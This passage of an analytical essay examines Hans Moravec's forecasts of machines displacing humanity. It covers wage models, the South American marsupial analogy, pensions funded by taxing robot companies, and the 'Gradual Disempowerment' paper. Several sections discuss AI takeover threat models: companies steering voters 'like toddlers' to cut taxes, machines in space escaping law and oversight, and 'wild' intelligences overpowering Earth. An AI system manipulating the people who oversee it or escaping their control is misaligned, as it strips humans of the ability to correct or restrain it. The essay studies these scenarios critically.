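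Hanson, the economist who had criticised Moravec's hardware forecasts, built a simple growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In the model, machines affect wages in two opposing ways. They make people more valuable in the jobs they still do, as a better computer does for an architect, and they take over other jobs. While computers are expensive, they take only the jobs that suit them best, and wages rise as computers improve. Once computers are cheap enough to do most jobs, the second effect can outweigh the first, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices. If prices halved every two years, a wage falling at the same rate would drop from 20 units to 2 in under seven years. Because wages rise before they fall in this model, rising wages are poor evidence that Moravec was wrong.

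Hanson expected wages to fall, but he did not conclude that humans would die out. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's view that the "tiny fraction" of future humans who are not robots might well keep a high standard of living, while most of our recognisable descendants, mostly robots, live near subsistence.

Much therefore depends on how widely ownership is spread. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017) modelled an economy in which only capitalists and skilled workers save. Automation raised output and inequality in nearly every variant they tried. In their main case, real wages fell and later recovered, but the recovery could take generations, too late to help a worker who could not buy food in the meantime.

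People who start with property can still lose it. An heir may spend too much, sign a bad contract with a company that negotiates better than any human lawyer, or lose land to a government that wants it for something else. Property can also pass from companies to people, but a company doesn't have to provide for old age or leave its property to heirs who may waste it. Over a long enough period, ownership could drift away from people without any theft. This process is slower and less certain than the one in *Robot*, where people are outbid.

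### The marsupials of South America

Moravec supported the market argument with a biological example. He wrote that ten million years ago the sea separated North and South America, and South America had marsupial equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals, whose young develop in the womb, crossed over from the north. They had "slightly more effective" metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, and within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. He argued that superior robots would affect people in the same way.

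Palaeontologists call this event the Great American Biotic Interchange, and almost every detail of Moravec's version is wrong. First, it took millions of years. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) collects 325 dated records of plants and animals moving between the continents. The earliest are about 23 million years old. The movement became continuous about 15 million years ago and intensified as the climate cooled. The land bridge was complete only about 3 million years ago, but according to *In the Wake of Invasion*, ground sloths had reached North America by about 9 million years ago, and a relative of the raccoon had reached South America by about 7.3 million years ago.

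Many of South America's mammals were placentals rather than marsupials, including its deer-like animals, sloths, armadillos, monkeys and guinea pigs. Its large mammalian predators, the sparassodonts, were close relatives of marsupials, and one of them, *Thylacosmilus*, had sabre teeth. The sparassodonts died out, but opossums, which are true marsupials, survived. About a hundred opossum species still live in the Americas, and one has spread as far north as Canada.

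Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals*, used nearly 20,000 fossil finds to work out why northern mammals became much better represented in South America than southern mammals did in North America. They estimated how often genera (groups of closely related species) moved, split and died out, and corrected for the poorer fossil record of the south. Northern genera were no more likely to cross than southern ones. In the main period of exchange, the rates were 0.65 and 0.60 crossings per genus per million years, too close to tell apart. Northern immigrants did not split into new genera significantly faster. The imbalance arose because southern natives had been dying out at home. Between 5.3 and 2.6 million years ago, the number of native genera fell by 52% in South America, compared with 25% in North America, so fewer were left to go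 north.

Those that remained did fairly well. This is how many genera of southern origin Carrillo and colleagues counted on each continent between 2.6 million and 126,000 years ago:

| Southern group | Genera in South America | Genera in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Sloths and anteaters | 16 | 9 |
| Armadillos and their relatives | 17 | 5 |
| Guinea pigs, porcupines and their relatives | 19 | 4 |
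| Notoungulates (native hoofed mammals) | 8 | 1 |
| Litopterns (native hoofed mammals) | 5 | 0 |

Mammals spread in both directions between North and South America, but unevenly. Today 45% of South American mammal genera descend from northern immigrants. In North America, 37% descend from southern immigrants if Central America is included, but only 10% if it is not.

The evidence is against competition having killed off the sparassodonts, the extinct southern animals for which that case once looked strongest. Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022), in *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators*, found that the group began to decline about 17 million years ago, almost ten million years before that relative of the raccoon arrived. Its rates of extinction and of forming new species tracked the diversity of its prey, the climate and the rise of the Andes, but not the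 number of rival predators. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared *Thylacosmilus* with *Smilodon*, the northern sabre-toothed cat that supposedly replaced it, and concluded that the two probably never lived in the same places. That comparison rests on very few fossils, with only 12 of *Thylacosmilus* and 16 of *Smilodon* from the period that mattered most.

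Why the native hoofed mammals declined is still an open question. Carrillo and colleagues list several possible causes, including a cooler and drier climate, a meteorite that struck the Pampas about 3.3 million years ago, and hunting by northern carnivores that the natives had not evolved alongside. They think hunting is a more plausible explanation than competition with northern grazers. Most of the southern fossils come from temperate lowlands, so nobody can say much about the tropics. Carrillo told Azar (2020), in *QnAs with Juan Carrillo*, that the story that southern mammals were less competitive is "an oversimplified version of what happened".

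Moravec wrote before these studies, and the older view he relied on was respectable, though his figure of a few thousand years was not. If carnivores did finish off some of the native animals, they did it by eating them, whereas the market argument doesn't require anyone to attack anyone. What humans have done to other species, which he mentioned briefly in the same passage, is a better example. The last litopterns and notoungulates survived until roughly the time people reached South America. Many animals have since disappeared because people wanted the land they lived on, which resembles being outbid.

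Moravec's economic argument does not depend on the analogy, but without it he has no historical evidence that a slight advantage leads to quick and nearly complete replacement.

### A pension for everyone

Moravec did not expect a completely free market. He thought governments could use the taxes they collect to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. In 1991 he had written that space industry would subsidise Earth as a nature preserve, but he did not explain who would make it pay until the 1993 essay, which gives that role to governments.

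Social Security, the American state pension, pays retired people out of the wages of current workers, and Moravec expected it to need help from general taxation when the baby boomers retired. Taxes on automated companies could provide that help. He told Dike Blair in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* that as automation pushed more workers out of their jobs, the government could gradually lower the retirement age to include them, until people retired at birth. Moravec liked the word "pension" because he was describing the retirement of "the entire original-model human race".

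Moravec also mentioned a proposal by James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards. In the early 1980s Albus suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. As owners, people could benefit from rising land and energy prices, but some would sell their shares and squander the money. They could not squander a lifetime pension in advance, although a government could cut it.

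The tax need not be large. If robot industries used 1,000 units of resources a day for every living person, a 1% tax would cover each person's 10 units. Companies have to earn the money to pay it, and in Moravec's scheme most of their income comes from human customers spending their pensions. A company that makes nothing people want cannot pay its taxes and goes out of business. As long as the system holds, competition rewards companies for pleasing people, whereas the free market rewarded them for outbidding people.

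To keep the system in place, he proposed several safeguards:

- Only humans vote. Moravec saw no reason to extend the vote to robots, and called it one of the very few advantages people would keep. He had few qualms about this, since engineers could build robots to enjoy serving.
- Company law goes into the machines themselves. A robot company's reasoning would be far beyond human understanding, but much simpler modules would determine which outcomes it preferred. People could require these modules to contain something like the whole of company law, including human rights, with weights to settle conflicts between rules. Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics were the model. A company built this way would not want to cheat, and would be "happy to die" to stay within the law.
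- Antitrust rules limit collusion and make any company that grows too large split into competitors.
- Law-abiding companies police the rest. If an accident or human malice produced an outlaw, the others would have a built-in duty to cut off its supplies or, if necessary, use force.
- Companies may sell people only limited powers, so that nobody can buy the means to do serious harm.

Two of these laws are in tension. Companies that can join forces against an outlaw can also join forces for other purposes, and the antitrust rules would have to permit the first and prevent the second. Moravec did expect companies to find creative readings of their built-in laws, and he allowed for a period of tuning to make the companies follow the intended meaning.

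Moravec also assumed that a machine's motives would sit in a small, separate part that people could read and adjust. The AI systems of the 2020s have no such part. Developers train them towards the behaviour they want and then test for it, but neither step is reliable. Writing company law into a machine's character is therefore much harder than he supposed.

### Two legal ways around the safeguards

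Suppose, though, that it worked, and every company sincerely obeyed the law. Moravec's own essay describes two things such companies would still do.

Moravec expected people to live in small, scattered communities he called tribes, each of which would tax the robot companies and pay its own members. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away and lose the revenue. He thought tribes would learn "modesty of expectation", as hunters learn not to exhaust their game. He also suggested that poorer countries might catch up by offering companies land and raw materials at lower tax, since a trained workforce would no longer matter. But if companies don't need to stay near their workers, every tribe has a reason to tax less than its neighbours, and nothing in his account stops tax revenue from falling below what people need to live.

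Governments can resist this to some extent. They can tax land, which companies cannot move, or tax sales where the customer lives. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum corporate tax of 15%, although the United States later obtained exemptions for its multinationals. A tribe too small to matter as a market would find it harder to resist. In Moravec's forecast, some companies eventually move off the Earth, beyond the reach of any tribe.

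Even a low tax eventually leaves the companies that pay it far behind any that escape it. If two companies start out equal and reinvest everything they have, but one pays 1% of its assets in tax each year, that company will be 37% as large as the other after a century and less than 1% as large after five centuries. Obeying the tax law therefore lowers a company's fitness in the biological sense, so untaxed competitors must be suppressed for as long as anyone wants to collect the pension.

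Companies would also learn to manipulate their customers. To win sales they would build ever more accurate models of human psychology, and Moravec expected them to steer people "with subtle cues and nudges, like adults redirecting toddlers". He presented this as one of the ways people would change under the new arrangement and did not connect it to voting. But the customers are also the voters who set the taxes, approve the built-in laws and decide whether a creative interpretation of those laws has gone too far. A company that can persuade people to want a product can probably persuade them that a lower tax would be good for everyone, and it has a commercial reason to try. A built-in ban on political persuasion might help, but someone would have to define what it covers, and companies would have a strong incentive to find gaps.

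In neither case does a company break a law, so the duty to suppress outlaws does not apply. Moravec seems to have accepted that the arrangement would not last. In his synopsis of *Robot*, he wrote that tame machines could support people "for a while", and that this would take "advance planning and diligent maintenance". That maintenance would fall to humans, whom he had compared to toddlers.

### *Gradual Disempowerment*

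More than thirty years after Moravec's essay, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) identified the same weakness from a different starting point. It argued that economies and governments serve people as well as they do because both need people. In the United States, wages account for about 60% of national income and consumer spending for about 70% of the economy, so most production is work by people for people. States need citizens to pay taxes, fill offices and serve in armies. If machines take over these roles, institutions could lose much of their reason to look after people, even if no AI system ever seizes power or disobeys an instruction.

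Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their say in what happens, much as in the retirement Moravec imagines. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't get even necessities, which is close to what *Robot* describes. They suggest absolute disempowerment could also happen through supply chains. As people's share of spending shrinks, companies might stop maintaining the supply chains that only people use, so someone with enough money for insulin might be unable to buy it because nobody makes it.

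*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the process, through managing how society adopts AI and providing for people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution by the state would only shift the problem. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes needs them to prosper and cooperate, but if it taxed machines instead and distributed the proceeds, it would need its citizens for very little while they depended on it for everything.

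Their example is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar revenue and so can give less attention to its citizens. Moravec had cited three such states, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as an encouraging preview of life after work, because oil money and foreign workers support their citizens in comfort. But his plan relies on the vote to protect the pension, and citizens of these countries have little power to vote their rulers out. Kuwait came closest, with an elected parliament that could obstruct the government, until the emir suspended it in 2024. The foreign workers, who stand in for the robots in his comparison, have no vote, and they outnumber the citizens in Kuwait and the Emirates.

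Norway and pensioners are both reasons not to push the comparison too far. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in most rich democracies are afraid to cut their benefits because so many of them vote. Both examples support Moravec's faith in the vote. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, and pensioners have working children who expect to retire one day, so neither case shows what happens when a state needs nobody's labour.

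Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its own people, and that machines could remove this limit. In Moravec's plan, the companies that the law is supposed to restrain also control the force that upholds it. If they stopped honouring the result of an election, they would not need any human's obedience, and voters would have no other force to send against them.

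*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. The criticism is fair but limited. Millions of people who had lost their incomes could interrupt much of that progress if they still had votes and the power grid still needed their work. People have the best chance of securing Moravec's pension while they can still threaten to strike, but he placed the votes on robot taxes mostly after the work had gone.

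## Why growth in space would favour machines over people

The pension Moravec proposed for humans would last only as long as governments could tax robot companies and make them obey the law. Both would be hard in space, and he had argued since 1978 that machines would multiply much faster there than people.

### Air, gravity and doubling times

People in space need air, food, shielding from radiation and some substitute for gravity. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed giant rotating habitats that would supply all of these. Moravec expected people to build some of them, but thought the habitats could not compete once machines matched human abilities. A robot can live in open space, run on full sunlight and tolerate hard radiation, so the money for a habitat could pay for another factory instead.

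In a companion essay, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) compared Apollo, which by his figures put people on the Moon for $40 billion, with Viking, which landed machines on Mars for $1 billion. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a Viking lander could not leave its landing spot, while the Apollo crews brought home 382 kilograms of rock. Moravec answered that a lander with human abilities, working on Mars for years, would have taught us far more than Apollo did.

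Moravec imagined solar-powered factories among the asteroids, where robots would mine raw material, turn it into components and assemble these into more robots. As long as they built machines faster than the old ones wore out, the system would grow exponentially. The first space industries would still have human supervisors, but keeping people alive in space costs so much that these industries would use more machinery per person than those on Earth. As the machines improved, people would become a "parasitic drag" on the communities that housed them. Communities with more machines per person would expand faster, and in the long run the ratio of people to machines would approach zero.

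Moravec gave no growth rates, so the ones below are only illustrative. Suppose mixed colonies of people and machines double in size every 20 years, machine-only colonies double every 5 years, and both start at the same size.

| Years | Mixed colonies | Machine colonies | Mixed share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 2 | 16 | 11% |
| 40 | 4 | 256 | 1.5% |
| 60 | 8 | 4,096 | 0.2% |
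| 80 | 16 | 65,536 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 32 | 1,048,576 | 0.003% |

After a century, the mixed colonies are 32 times their original size, and nobody has attacked them or taken anything from them. Moravec wrote in the companion essay that humans would "not necessarily become fewer", but that machines would multiply faster.

The table also depends on an unstated assumption about what people cost. Mixed colonies with the same machines as the others would grow at the slower rate if they spent three quarters of their surplus on their human members. To go on doubling only every 20 years, they would have to keep spending that share as they got richer, so either the human population or its standard of living would have to grow as fast as the machinery. If both stayed constant instead, the people would cost about 1% of the surplus after 40 years, and after a century the mixed colonies would have 20% of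 the total instead of 0.003%.

The ratio of people to machines falls towards zero in both versions, so nobody can tell from the ratio alone how well people are living. People end up with almost nothing only if their consumption keeps growing along with the economy or they lose what they own.

### When the frontier fills

Both versions assume that there is always more room and material. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) points out that exponential colonisation cannot continue, because every colonist takes up space. A seed factory of 100 metric tons, the size in NASA's lunar study, would outweigh the entire asteroid belt in about 270 years if it doubled its mass every five years. Colonists could then move on to planets and other stars, but nothing travels faster than light, so the volume within their reach grows at most with the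 cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth.

Suppose the free material runs out when the mixed colonies hold 0.003% of the belt. If the colonies respect each other's claims, the shares stay roughly the same, and the people have about 70 trillion tons of rock to live on. If they don't, a colony can grow only by taking from its neighbours, and the machine colonies are more than 30,000 times larger. Moravec expected the competition to change at this point. He told Blair that robots at the edge would live like frontiersmen, while those surrounded by other robots would have to compete by thinking.

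People could also set limits before the race began, for example by reserving part of the asteroid belt for slower colonies. Moravec thought competition between countries ruled this out. In the companion essay he wrote that if the United States alone stopped developing technology, it would soon succumb to Soviet arms or its trading partners' economic success, and that worldwide restraint would take an "evil and unlikely miracle". Yet countries sometimes agree to leave a place alone. A treaty has banned mining in Antarctica since 1998, although its members gave up very little, because nobody knew how to mine there at a profit.

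### How companies and people become Exes

Moravec assumed in his 1978 essays that machines would go into space, and by 1993 he had an explanation of why. Voters would heavily tax large or dangerous facilities on Earth, while customers would demand ever more impressive products, which would require ever larger research projects. In space, a company could build enormous structures, use as much sunlight as it liked, and keep dangerous organisms far from anyone they might harm. It would only need to send a small "seed" to an asteroid, where the machines would grow into a research division that radioed its designs back to Earth.

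The trouble starts when the parent company goes bankrupt. Its division still has power, materials and superhuman intelligence, but it no longer has customers, a tax bill or anyone supervising it. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired profile by Charles Platt, Moravec said the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

Losing control of a superintelligence through bankruptcy seems avoidable. Under ordinary law, a failed firm's assets pass to its creditors, and voters could require every space division to have a built-in rule to find a new owner or shut down if its owner went bankrupt. Moravec did not discuss such a rule. It would stop bankruptcy from producing Exes, but he also wanted to create some on purpose.

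Some people would want to become more than human, and company law would not bind someone who had turned into a robot of unlimited size. Moravec feared that a ban would drive such people underground and lead to "very ugly confrontations" when others found them. He also feared that without any restriction they might trample the planet, perhaps by accident. His compromise would let people on Earth improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human bounds. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up their legal status as a human being, and with it their pension, their vote, the protection of the company police and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money for a comfortable homestead in space and complete freedom there. Moravec thought voters might also let them leave a copy behind, adjusted to prefer staying.

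This exile rule gives ambitious people a legal way to get what they want, so fewer of them should seek it in secret. It does nothing about anyone who wants both the power and the Earth. It also sends the people most eager to grow to the place where they can grow fastest, with a promise that no one on Earth will hinder them.

Once in space, former people and former companies would gradually become hard to tell apart. They would swap design tips and rebuild themselves, and the companies' built-in laws would matter less and less, with no voters to direct the changes.

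### Trade and predation among the Exes

Moravec compared the Exes to the creatures in a drop of pond water, except that some might be as large as planets. They would specialise, with some defending territory near a planet, close to the Sun or out among the comets, and others leaving for nearby stars. They would trade inventions, skills and even entire personalities. He expected occasional clashes, but thought superintelligent rivals would usually see far enough ahead to settle for a compromise, a joint venture or a merger. Large Exes would absorb small ones, and would sometimes divide or found colonies. Hardware and software parasites would evolve too, many of them from parts of larger beings.

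If an Ex failed to keep up, its neighbours would probably take its space, materials, energy and useful thoughts, and reorganise them for their own purposes. Moravec thought this might happen routinely to people who stayed on Earth too long before leaving. *Robot* suggests two alternatives, in passages that Jim Fehlinger copied to a mailing list (*Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, 2001). Emigrants could spend their severance payment on a fast starship and escape as "morsels too tiny to be worth pursuit". Or they could negotiate terms in advance with the Ex that was going to absorb them, as students do with company recruiters.

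Fehlinger supposed that all this was normal for anyone with a Darwinian view of life. A reply under the same title objected that Moravec was only working out which niches might exist and who might fill them, that he left room for contracts, and that nothing in the passages showed Exes lying in wait for newcomers from Earth. Moravec did leave room for contracts, but he also compared the newcomers to baby turtles crossing a beach under "greedy swooping birds", which comes close to describing Exes lying in wait.

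A strong Ex might have little reason to keep a contract with a weak one. Moravec told Platt that wars would be rare because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". That is a good reason for two equals not to fight, but an Ex the size of a planet would waste very little energy fighting a newcomer with one asteroid. If the larger Ex could use the asteroid ten times as well as its owner, it might easily gain more by taking the asteroid than by trading.

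Moravec's other reason was reputation. Exes would live indefinitely and could remember how billions of others had behaved, so cheats would struggle to find partners. Reputation protects newcomers only if the other Exes regard eating them as cheating. If every Ex eats newcomers, partners who see an Ex do so learn nothing new about how it would treat them.

### Whether tame machines could hold Earth

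Moravec called machines "tame" if they were subject to Earth's laws and taxes, and "wild" if they were beyond their reach. To protect Earth from the wild ones, he suggested extending the companies' built-in duty to suppress outlaws into a planetary defence. But in the same essay he expected the space frontier to develop faster than Earth's "tame economy", which means the defenders would keep falling behind.

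With the doubling times used above, 20 years for Earth and 5 for space, the Exes' strength relative to Earth's doubles every six years and eight months. If Earth's companies start out a thousand times stronger, the Exes catch up in 66 years, and if they start out a million times stronger, it takes 133 years. If defence is so much easier than attack that Earth can hold off an enemy a hundred times its size, Earth can hold out for another 44 years.

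The Exes' growth would slow as they filled the solar system, but by then the imbalance could be enormous. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so Exes that collected the rest would have two billion times as much solar power as Earth. They might leave Earth alone for a long time because asteroids are easier for machines to use. But Earth weighs about 2,500 times as much as the whole asteroid belt, so Exes that had used up the belt would have a reason to come back.

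Law-abiding companies would do better to build their own forces in space, where they could grow almost as fast as the Exes. A yearly tax of 1% of their assets would slow them far less than a doubling time four times as long. This would work only if the companies' space divisions stayed loyal while redesigning themselves. The defenders could also stop dangerous Exes early, since an emigrant with one homestead is weak at first, but this would violate the exile rule, under which emigrants are to be left alone.

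Even in Moravec's own view, the defence could only delay a takeover by the machines. When Platt remarked that the system of built-in laws and police seemed unstable, Moravec replied, "It is unstable." Everything would depend, he said, on how well people designed the machines and the laws that controlled them. He expected that machines in space would quickly outstrip those on Earth, eventually want the planet for themselves, and make the takeover "swift and painless". *Robot* repeats the warning in another passage Fehlinger copied: "The genteel earthling lifestyle cannot last forever." Moravec also wrote in his summary of the book, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, that the future belonged to the wild intelligences.

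### *Burning the Cosmic Commons*

Moravec described the Exes' competition mostly through analogies. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) used mathematics to ask which colonists would end up at the frontier if they spread from star to star for long enough.

In his model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis" such as a star and builds a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Many of them die on the way, from internal failures or collisions with dust. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first gets it, because nobody can enforce a claim ahead of a frontier that moves at a large fraction of the speed of light. The number of new colonies that each colony can expect to found is

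G = R ÷ (C × A)

where R is the resources it has built up by launch time, C is the cost of a seed and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Waiting longer raises R but delays the next generation.

Hanson showed that G settles at 1 for colonists at the very front, so the winners are not those with the highest G. If colonists at the front were still increasing in number, some could pull ahead by launching a little earlier or flying a little farther and accepting fewer descendants. This continues until each colony only just replaces itself, however many seeds it launches.

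A made-up example shows why the slower-growing colonists win. Suppose that colonists stop every 10 light years, that their seeds fly at half the speed of light, and that one seed in ten survives. Hasty colonists launch 10 seeds after 10 years and found one new colony. Patient colonists launch 100 seeds after 20 years and found ten. Including the 20-year flight, a hasty generation takes 30 years and a patient one takes 40. After 1,200 years, the hasty colonists are 400 light years out and the patient ones only 300. The hasty colonists have therefore claimed every new star at the frontier, even though the patient ones multiply faster where they have room.

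Moravec wrote in 1978 that the societies able to "sustain the most rapid expansion" would dominate, without distinguishing between growing in number and spreading farther. *The Great Filter*, another of Hanson's essays from the 1990s, also described slow colonists being outnumbered. Doubling time matters most inside the solar system while free material lasts, but at an interstellar frontier the time of arrival matters instead.

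In the model, tougher seeds also have a very large advantage. If a plain seed has one chance in a trillion of surviving a flight, halving the risk per light year raises that to one in a million, because the new probability is the square root of the old one. On average, as many seeds would then survive from a million launched as from a trillion plain ones. If the risk were halved again, a thousand would be enough. A human crew would therefore be a severe disadvantage, because it would make a seed both slower and more fragile.

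Hanson compared the frontier to a wildfire, which burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. Colonists at the front use whatever supports rapid growth and don't care what state they leave an oasis of resources in. Those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of settling down. He thought such a wave might have passed our solar system without touching it, which would explain why so much starlight around us seems to go unused. If so, astronomers should see a wall of fresh activity in the distance, and they have not found one.

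The result depends on colonists differing in strategy, passing their strategies on and having many generations to compete. Hanson also assumed that technology had stopped improving and that colonists did not coordinate on a large scale. A decade later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) gave the whole scenario at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. This claim is narrower than Moravec's because it concerns only those near the frontier of settlement.

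### The stars behind the frontier

Most colonised space will eventually lie far behind the frontier. When Hanson discussed the idea on a mailing list in March 1998, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders, leaving the interior relatively untouched. Hanson (1998), in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model.

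In his 2008 chapter, he argues that colonists can stay competitive in the race even if they occasionally leave a few members behind to settle. The settlers have plenty of time to develop their oasis and can then hold it, because sending an invasion force between stars would take more resources than the oasis would provide. Long-range weapons might destroy an oasis with little effort, but the attacker would not gain its resources. Selection for speed works only weakly against leaving settlers behind, so the interior could fill with colonists whose aims have little to do with winning races.

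This is nearly the opposite of Moravec's picture, in which a slow Ex gets eaten. The difference comes mainly from distance. Moravec's Exes share one solar system, where a neighbour might be only months away, while Hanson's colonists live light years apart. Slow colonists with their own star might therefore survive. Distance would do little to protect Earth, because its most dangerous neighbours would be in the same solar system.

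Hanson and Moravec also differ about when control from home fails. In the 2008 chapter, the home system has the advantage while its economy and technology are growing quickly, because it can send richer and better-equipped forces after colonists who break the rules. Control fails later, when growth at home slows and enough different colonists are moving away fast enough. In Moravec's forecast, the frontier outgrows Earth from the start, so Earth has much less time to enforce its rules. People therefore have Hanson's early advantage only if they keep control of the industry in space as part of the home economy. They give it up if they confine tame machines to Earth.

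*Space races*, a later study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, challenges the assumption that colonists must travel in short hops. Hanson's colonists stop often, so selection has many generations in which to favour the fastest, whereas long-range probes would go through very few. Hanson assumed that no seed could reliably cross a million light years in one flight, but even much shorter flights would make a difference. A wave that crossed the galaxy's 100,000 light years in hops of 10 would need 10,000 generations. If a probe made the crossing in one flight, the colonists on the far side would be the first generation and would still have whatever aims their senders gave them.

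## Competition among digital minds for memory and computing time

When the free material runs out, a colony of machines can keep growing without robbing its neighbours if it gets more use out of the matter it already has. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, argued that competition would turn increasingly on this. As the frontier shrank, machines would rebuild their territory into finer and finer computing hardware, until every bit of activity in the inhabited universe was a useful computation. He called the result cyberspace. Its inhabitants would be programs, including some "uploads", human minds that had moved into computers. (Moravec himself called the move "downloading".)

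### What it costs to exist

In Moravec's cyberspace, minds need memory and computing time to live, and they earn both by working. Some do the equivalent of manual labour, turning raw matter into hardware or improving existing hardware. Others solve engineering problems, write programs that customers can add to their own minds, arrange deals for a commission, or run banks that lend memory and time. Artists sell work whose price depends on taste. A mind that earns less than its upkeep shrinks and disappears, or merges with another venture. Moravec thought the closest parallel was the way companies grow, split and consolidate.

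He also estimated how much room there would be:

- A human mind takes up less than 10¹⁵ bits, or about 125 terabytes, which would fit on five large hard drives in 2026.
- A simulated body and surroundings take a thousand times as much, which brings the total to 10¹⁸ bits.
- A city of a million such people therefore needs 10²⁴ bits.
- The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. At 100 atoms per bit it could store 10⁵⁴ bits, enough for 10³⁰ cities.

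Nearly all of those atoms are in the Sun, so someone would have to take the Sun apart to reach his total. The planets alone would provide about a hundredth of it. (He went on to the visible universe and got 10⁵¹ cities, though his own figures multiply to 10⁵².)

Minds that can copy themselves could run out of room even in Moravec's solar system. Eight billion people with simulated bodies would fill less than one part in 10²⁶ of it, but if their number doubled every year, they would fill the rest in 87 years. If everyone then gave up their simulated bodies, the space they saved would last only ten more years.

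Suppose that 10¹⁵ bits of memory rent for 1 unit a day, and that an AI and an upload each earn 3 units a day for the same work. The AI pays 1 unit in rent and saves 2, though Moravec thought it could probably manage with less memory than a human mind. The upload pays 1,000 units a day to keep its body and surroundings, so it loses 997 a day and would use up savings of a million units in less than three years. It needs a thousand times as much as the AI to live, compared with five times as much for a person as for a robot in the earlier example of robot companies.

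An upload that owned its memory could keep its body no matter how little it earned, but it would forgo the 999 units a day it could earn by renting out the space.

The thousandfold figure is probably too high, because it assumes a private world for every upload. Suppose that a body takes ten times as much memory as a mind, and that a thousand uploads share the surroundings, which make up the rest. Each upload then uses about 12 units instead of 1,000. Video games save computation in a similar way by drawing in detail only what the player can see. But an upload that uses 12 units and earns 3 will still run out of resources, though more slowly.

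### How the body goes

An upload has other problems besides rent. Moravec compared a human mind in cyberspace to someone in a deep diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. The upload can deal with other programs only if it sees them as animals or demons, with data as books and accounts as piles of coins. It has to pay for the computing that produces these pictures and for the computing its own mind uses to turn them back into ideas.

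The obvious way for an upload to save memory and computing time is to delete its simulated body and the parts of its mind that interpret raw sensation. It has to replace them with a smaller program that has roughly the same effect on its consciousness, because people deprived of sensation begin to hallucinate (after about twelve hours in a flotation tank, by Moravec's account). The upload still experiences colours, smells and faces, but only in the detail it would have noticed anyway.

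This saves most of the rent, but the upload still thinks more slowly than AIs built for the work. A chess program, for example, doesn't need to picture a board because it works directly on a compact mathematical description of the position. So the upload buys programs from the AIs to replace some of its innermost mental processes, and later buys more. Eventually its thinking shows no trace that it once had a body. Moravec admired the clarity of such a mind, but wrote that it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

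Nobody forces the upload to do any of this, and at each step it gets something it wants in a favorable trade. Moravec accepted that a few humans might make a living from "human-flavored art", but he expected most to feel strong pressure to streamline themselves.

### Whether the person survives

Six years earlier, Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, had argued that moving into a computer need not kill anyone. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a clump of about 100 neurons, and writes a program that behaves as the clump does. The patient holds a button that switches between the neurons and the program. When they are satisfied that there is no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and goes on to the next clump. (A brain with 100 billion neurons has a billion such clumps, so at one a second the operation would last more than thirty years. In his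 1989 version the surgeon works in layers.)

The button is a weaker test than it looks, because if the program sends the same signals to the rest of the brain as the neurons did, the patient will report no difference even if some experience has been lost. The philosopher John Searle made this argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he imagined a patient whose consciousness shrinks while their behaviour stays the same. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that such a patient would reason perfectly well but be systematically wrong about their own experience, which he found very hard to believe. No experiment has settled the matter.

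Moravec argued for "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in a head and body, and "the rest is mere jelly". He preferred this to what he called body identity, the view that a person is a particular piece of matter, so a copy is an impostor. He compared a person to the sentence "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books print it. Changing it to "I am not peanut butter" makes a second message.

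But people change as they live, so two active copies gradually become two people. Moravec thought that destroying a copy the moment it is made kills nobody, but that destroying either one after they have lived separately for a year is murder. He gave no exact point at which they become distinct, and compared the problem to asking when a fetus becomes a person.

Moravec held that a person survives even a radical rewriting of their program, as long as the new version is mathematically equivalent to the old one. The upload that sold its simulated body comes fairly close to meeting this condition, because the body's replacement is supposed to produce about the same experience. It no longer meets the condition when it buys better inner processes, because it wants them for the different results they give. By Moravec's test, then, the person begins to disappear when the upload replaces the way it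 reasons and chooses.

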